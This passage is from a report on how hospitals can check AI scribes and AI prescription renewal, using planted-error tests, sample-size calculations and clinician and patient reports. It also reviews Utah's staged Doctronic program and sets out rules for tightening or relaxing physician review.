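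2. **Have each doctor hold a short visit with an actor, with the scribe recording.** Otherwise the doctor can't check the draft against their memory of the visit.
3. **Have a second person plant the errors.** This person first compares the draft with the recording and corrects the scribe's own errors, then adds new ones and logs them. Good candidates are errors that audits have found in the hospital's real drafts, including omissions. Some drafts should have no errors.
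4. **Recreate clinic conditions.** The doctor should get the draft on the usual screen, after the usual delay, with the usual 90 seconds to check it.
5. **Score against rules written in advance.** Count an error as caught only if the doctor fixed it or stopped the note. Count correct statements that the doctor made wrong as well.
6. **Show the doctors what they missed,** then delete the invented patients.

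Doctors should know that some drafts contain planted errors, and that nobody will use the results to discipline them. They will probably read more carefully than usual, so they may catch more errors in the test than in routine work. Errors will also be more frequent in the test than in routine work. At Davis about one draft in 19 had a serious error, so planting 60 errors at that rate would take more than 1,100 drafts. If people become less watchful when errors are rare, a test with an error in every second draft will overstate the catch rate.

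Testing a scribe by itself can help a hospital choose a product, but it can't show how many of the scribe's errors a doctor would catch. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated consultations and found incorrect, incomplete and invented information.

Hospitals can test alert reviewers in a similar way, by running drills with invented patients whose vital signs get worse. One drill should include a false reading from a loose blood pressure cuff, and in another the patient should deteriorate without setting off an alert.

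### How many planted errors are enough

If doctors catch 40 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 77%. A sample of 60 is enough to rule out the 90% catch rate that a safety case might assume, but too small to reliably detect most changes. The next table shows how many planted errors each round needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 67%, at the usual 5% significance level.

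| Catch rate falls to | Planted errors needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 40% | 54 |
| 50% | 137 |
| 57% | 370 |

With 60 errors in each round, a hospital would miss a fall to 50% slightly more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital needs 137 errors in each round. If the first round had only 60, even thousands in the second wouldn't be enough, because the starting figure would still be too uncertain.

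These calculations assume that errors are independent, which makes the interval too narrow when the same doctor reviews several. Suppose 10 doctors review six errors each, and each doctor's results are modestly correlated (0.1). The 60 errors then provide about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval widens to 51% to 79%. Recruiting more doctors narrows the interval more than giving each doctor more drafts.

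Six errors are also too few to judge an individual doctor. A doctor who catches two-thirds of errors in the long run will catch two or fewer out of six about 10% of the time. In a group of 10 such doctors, one is likely to score that low by chance.

### What clinicians report

Most AI scribes let the doctor comment on a draft, which takes much less work than an audit. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analyzed such comments at the University of California, San Francisco. The study covered 50,123 outpatient visits between June 2024 and October 2025, in which 470 physicians used the same vendor's scribe.

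The physicians left written comments on 467 visits, or 0.93%. The researchers used software to group comments with similar content, then removed 77 that were unrelated to safety. Of the remaining 390 comments, 72 (18.5%) were about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. Another 15.1% were about poor records of discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery, and 9.5% were about confusion over who had said what or who was present.

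The 18.5% is a share of comments, not of notes. Medication comments came from about one visit in 700, which would be a very low error rate if physicians had reported every error, but they clearly didn't. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one sent 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. If serious errors were as common as in the Davis drafts, about 2,650 of these drafts would have contained one, several times the total number of safety comments.

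Voluntary reports undercount errors for at least two reasons. A busy doctor may correct the draft and move on, as Dai and colleagues point out, so the lack of a report doesn't mean that the draft was safe. A doctor who signs a draft without noticing an error won't report it, so the reports leave out the errors that the checkpoint failed to stop.

The mix of comments also depends on who writes them. Problems with sleep medicine made up 17.2% of the safety comments, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. A hospital that ranked its AI scribe's faults by number of comments might therefore have fixed sleep notes first.

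Comments are still a good way to discover kinds of error that nobody thought to audit. To estimate how common those errors are, the hospital could ask doctors to rate randomly chosen drafts. Doctors at Davis took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, but most completed fewer forms than they had agreed to.

### What patients notice

Besides the clinician, only the patient knows what happened in the visit, and some patients read their notes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a nationally representative YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to submit.

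Several of those people had found errors that their clinician missed. One was a health professional who noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the AI-generated notes in the NHS app didn't match what the patient had meant to say. But one person thought a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

Stanciuc gives two more examples from the watchdog's warning. One patient received a false diagnosis of demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, because the scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. Another patient's summary included an instruction to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

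The stories show that errors get past clinicians, but 44 volunteers can't show how often. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. Errors in NHS records are common anyway. In an earlier survey for Healthwatch England, one adult in four had spotted a mistake in their records (Pharmacy Business, *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*). The hospital should therefore record whether a scribe drafted the note that a patient complains about, and compare complaint rates for notes drafted with and without a scribe.

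Patients underreport errors too. Of 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe. Many of their clinicians probably didn't use one, but patients who don't know about a scribe can't report its errors. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. A hospital that makes this commitment should have figures showing that its clinicians do check.

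Healthwatch England wants services to tell patients whom to contact about errors in their records. A hospital could also phone a random sample of patients the day after a visit to ask what they understood about their drugs and next steps. The calls would reach even patients who never open the app.

Formal incident counts are scarce. A hospital can't conclude much from a low count, such as the single adverse event in the UCLA trial, or from having no reports at all, until it knows what share of known errors staff report. It can check this by counting how many of the serious errors found in an audit already had an incident report.

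### Utah's plan to reduce physician review

Utah has a formal plan for stepping physician review down in stages. It concerns Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with no controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

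- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The planned lighter review had not begun seven months after the January 2026 launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase. It describes the second phase as a review of a 10% sample, which would be much lighter than the agreement's review of all 1,000 patients.

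Results from the first five months show why agreement is a weak measure. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed only the other 9%, where the first had asked for more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the figure from 91% to 97%. But a renewal that the first physician wrongly approved would never have reached the second.

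The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might have seen nothing wrong. A physician who approved everything unread would have agreed with the AI 100% of the time. Planted errors would help distinguish that physician from a careful one.

When the AI declined to renew and passed the case to a physician, 31% of the reviewers' verdicts called it overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would save patients some trouble, but it would change the product tested in the first phase, so the count of 250 should arguably start again.

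The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as physician agreement and the rate at which pharmacists query renewals, but sets no passing thresholds. The number of patients determines when review gets lighter. A first phase of 250 cases with no serious errors would prove little about rare harms, because the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

The state can also end the agreement at any time. The changes it has already made include removing one drug from the list and having a third party validate the company's data, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements between physicians and the AI carried at most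 "minor-to-moderate" risk.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that eleven members of the licensing board asked the state to halt the program. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair answer for the first phase, but the department won't be able to give it in the third.

Utah has since used similar steps in other programs. Legion Health, a psychiatric refill service, has the same thresholds of 250 and 1,000, but they count requests instead of patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. In October 2026 the state approved an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Hospitals shouldn't copy the numbers for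 visit notes, because a renewal starts from a prescription that a clinician already wrote, while a note can contain an error in any line.

### When to tighten review, and when to relax it

A hospital should write its rules for responding to results before the first ones arrive, because a bad figure is tempting to explain away once the product is popular. It should also name someone who can switch the software off without waiting for a committee.

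| What the results show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Serious errors in signed notes exceed the hospital's limit, or one reaches a patient | Tighten review: protect more time for it, require confirmation of the affected field and audit more notes |
| Reviewers often miss one kind of planted error, and the drafts haven't changed | Train them on that error, change what the screen shows, and test again |
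| The same error keeps appearing in different doctors' drafts, or drafts get worse after an update | Change the product: demand a fix, return to the old version or turn off the feature |
| Reviewers usually miss a dangerous error and nobody can fix its cause quickly, or staff can't answer the alerts | Switch off that output until someone solves the problem |
| A large audit finds very few serious errors in the original drafts | Consider lighter review of that output only |

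The hospital should require stronger evidence to relax review than to tighten it, because relaxing it by mistake can injure someone, while tightening it by mistake wastes some time. It should tighten review when its best estimate of the serious error rate is over the limit, and relax it only when the whole confidence interval is under the limit. If the limit is 2% of signed notes, the audit that found 12 serious errors in 400 notes is a reason to tighten review. Its estimate is 3%, with an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%, so the hospital should tighten review even though the true rate might be under 2%.

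A decision to lighten review should rest on evidence about uncorrected drafts. The error rate in signed notes may be low only because doctors are reading carefully, and it would rise if they stopped. High agreement with the AI and light editing are equally weak evidence, since careless review produces both. The evidence should come from independent auditors and cover the current version of the software and the kinds of patients it will be used for.

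Auditors would also have to check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors to be reasonably sure that fewer than one draft in 1,000 has one. At the Davis rate, they would find about 160. On that evidence, lighter review of whole visit notes is a long way off, though a narrower output, such as a letter confirming an appointment, might pass.

A hospital that relaxes review should keep checking a random sample of outputs and restore full review automatically after a serious error or a major update. The sample has to be large enough that it is likely to include faulty outputs. If 1% of 1,000 monthly outputs are faulty, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance.
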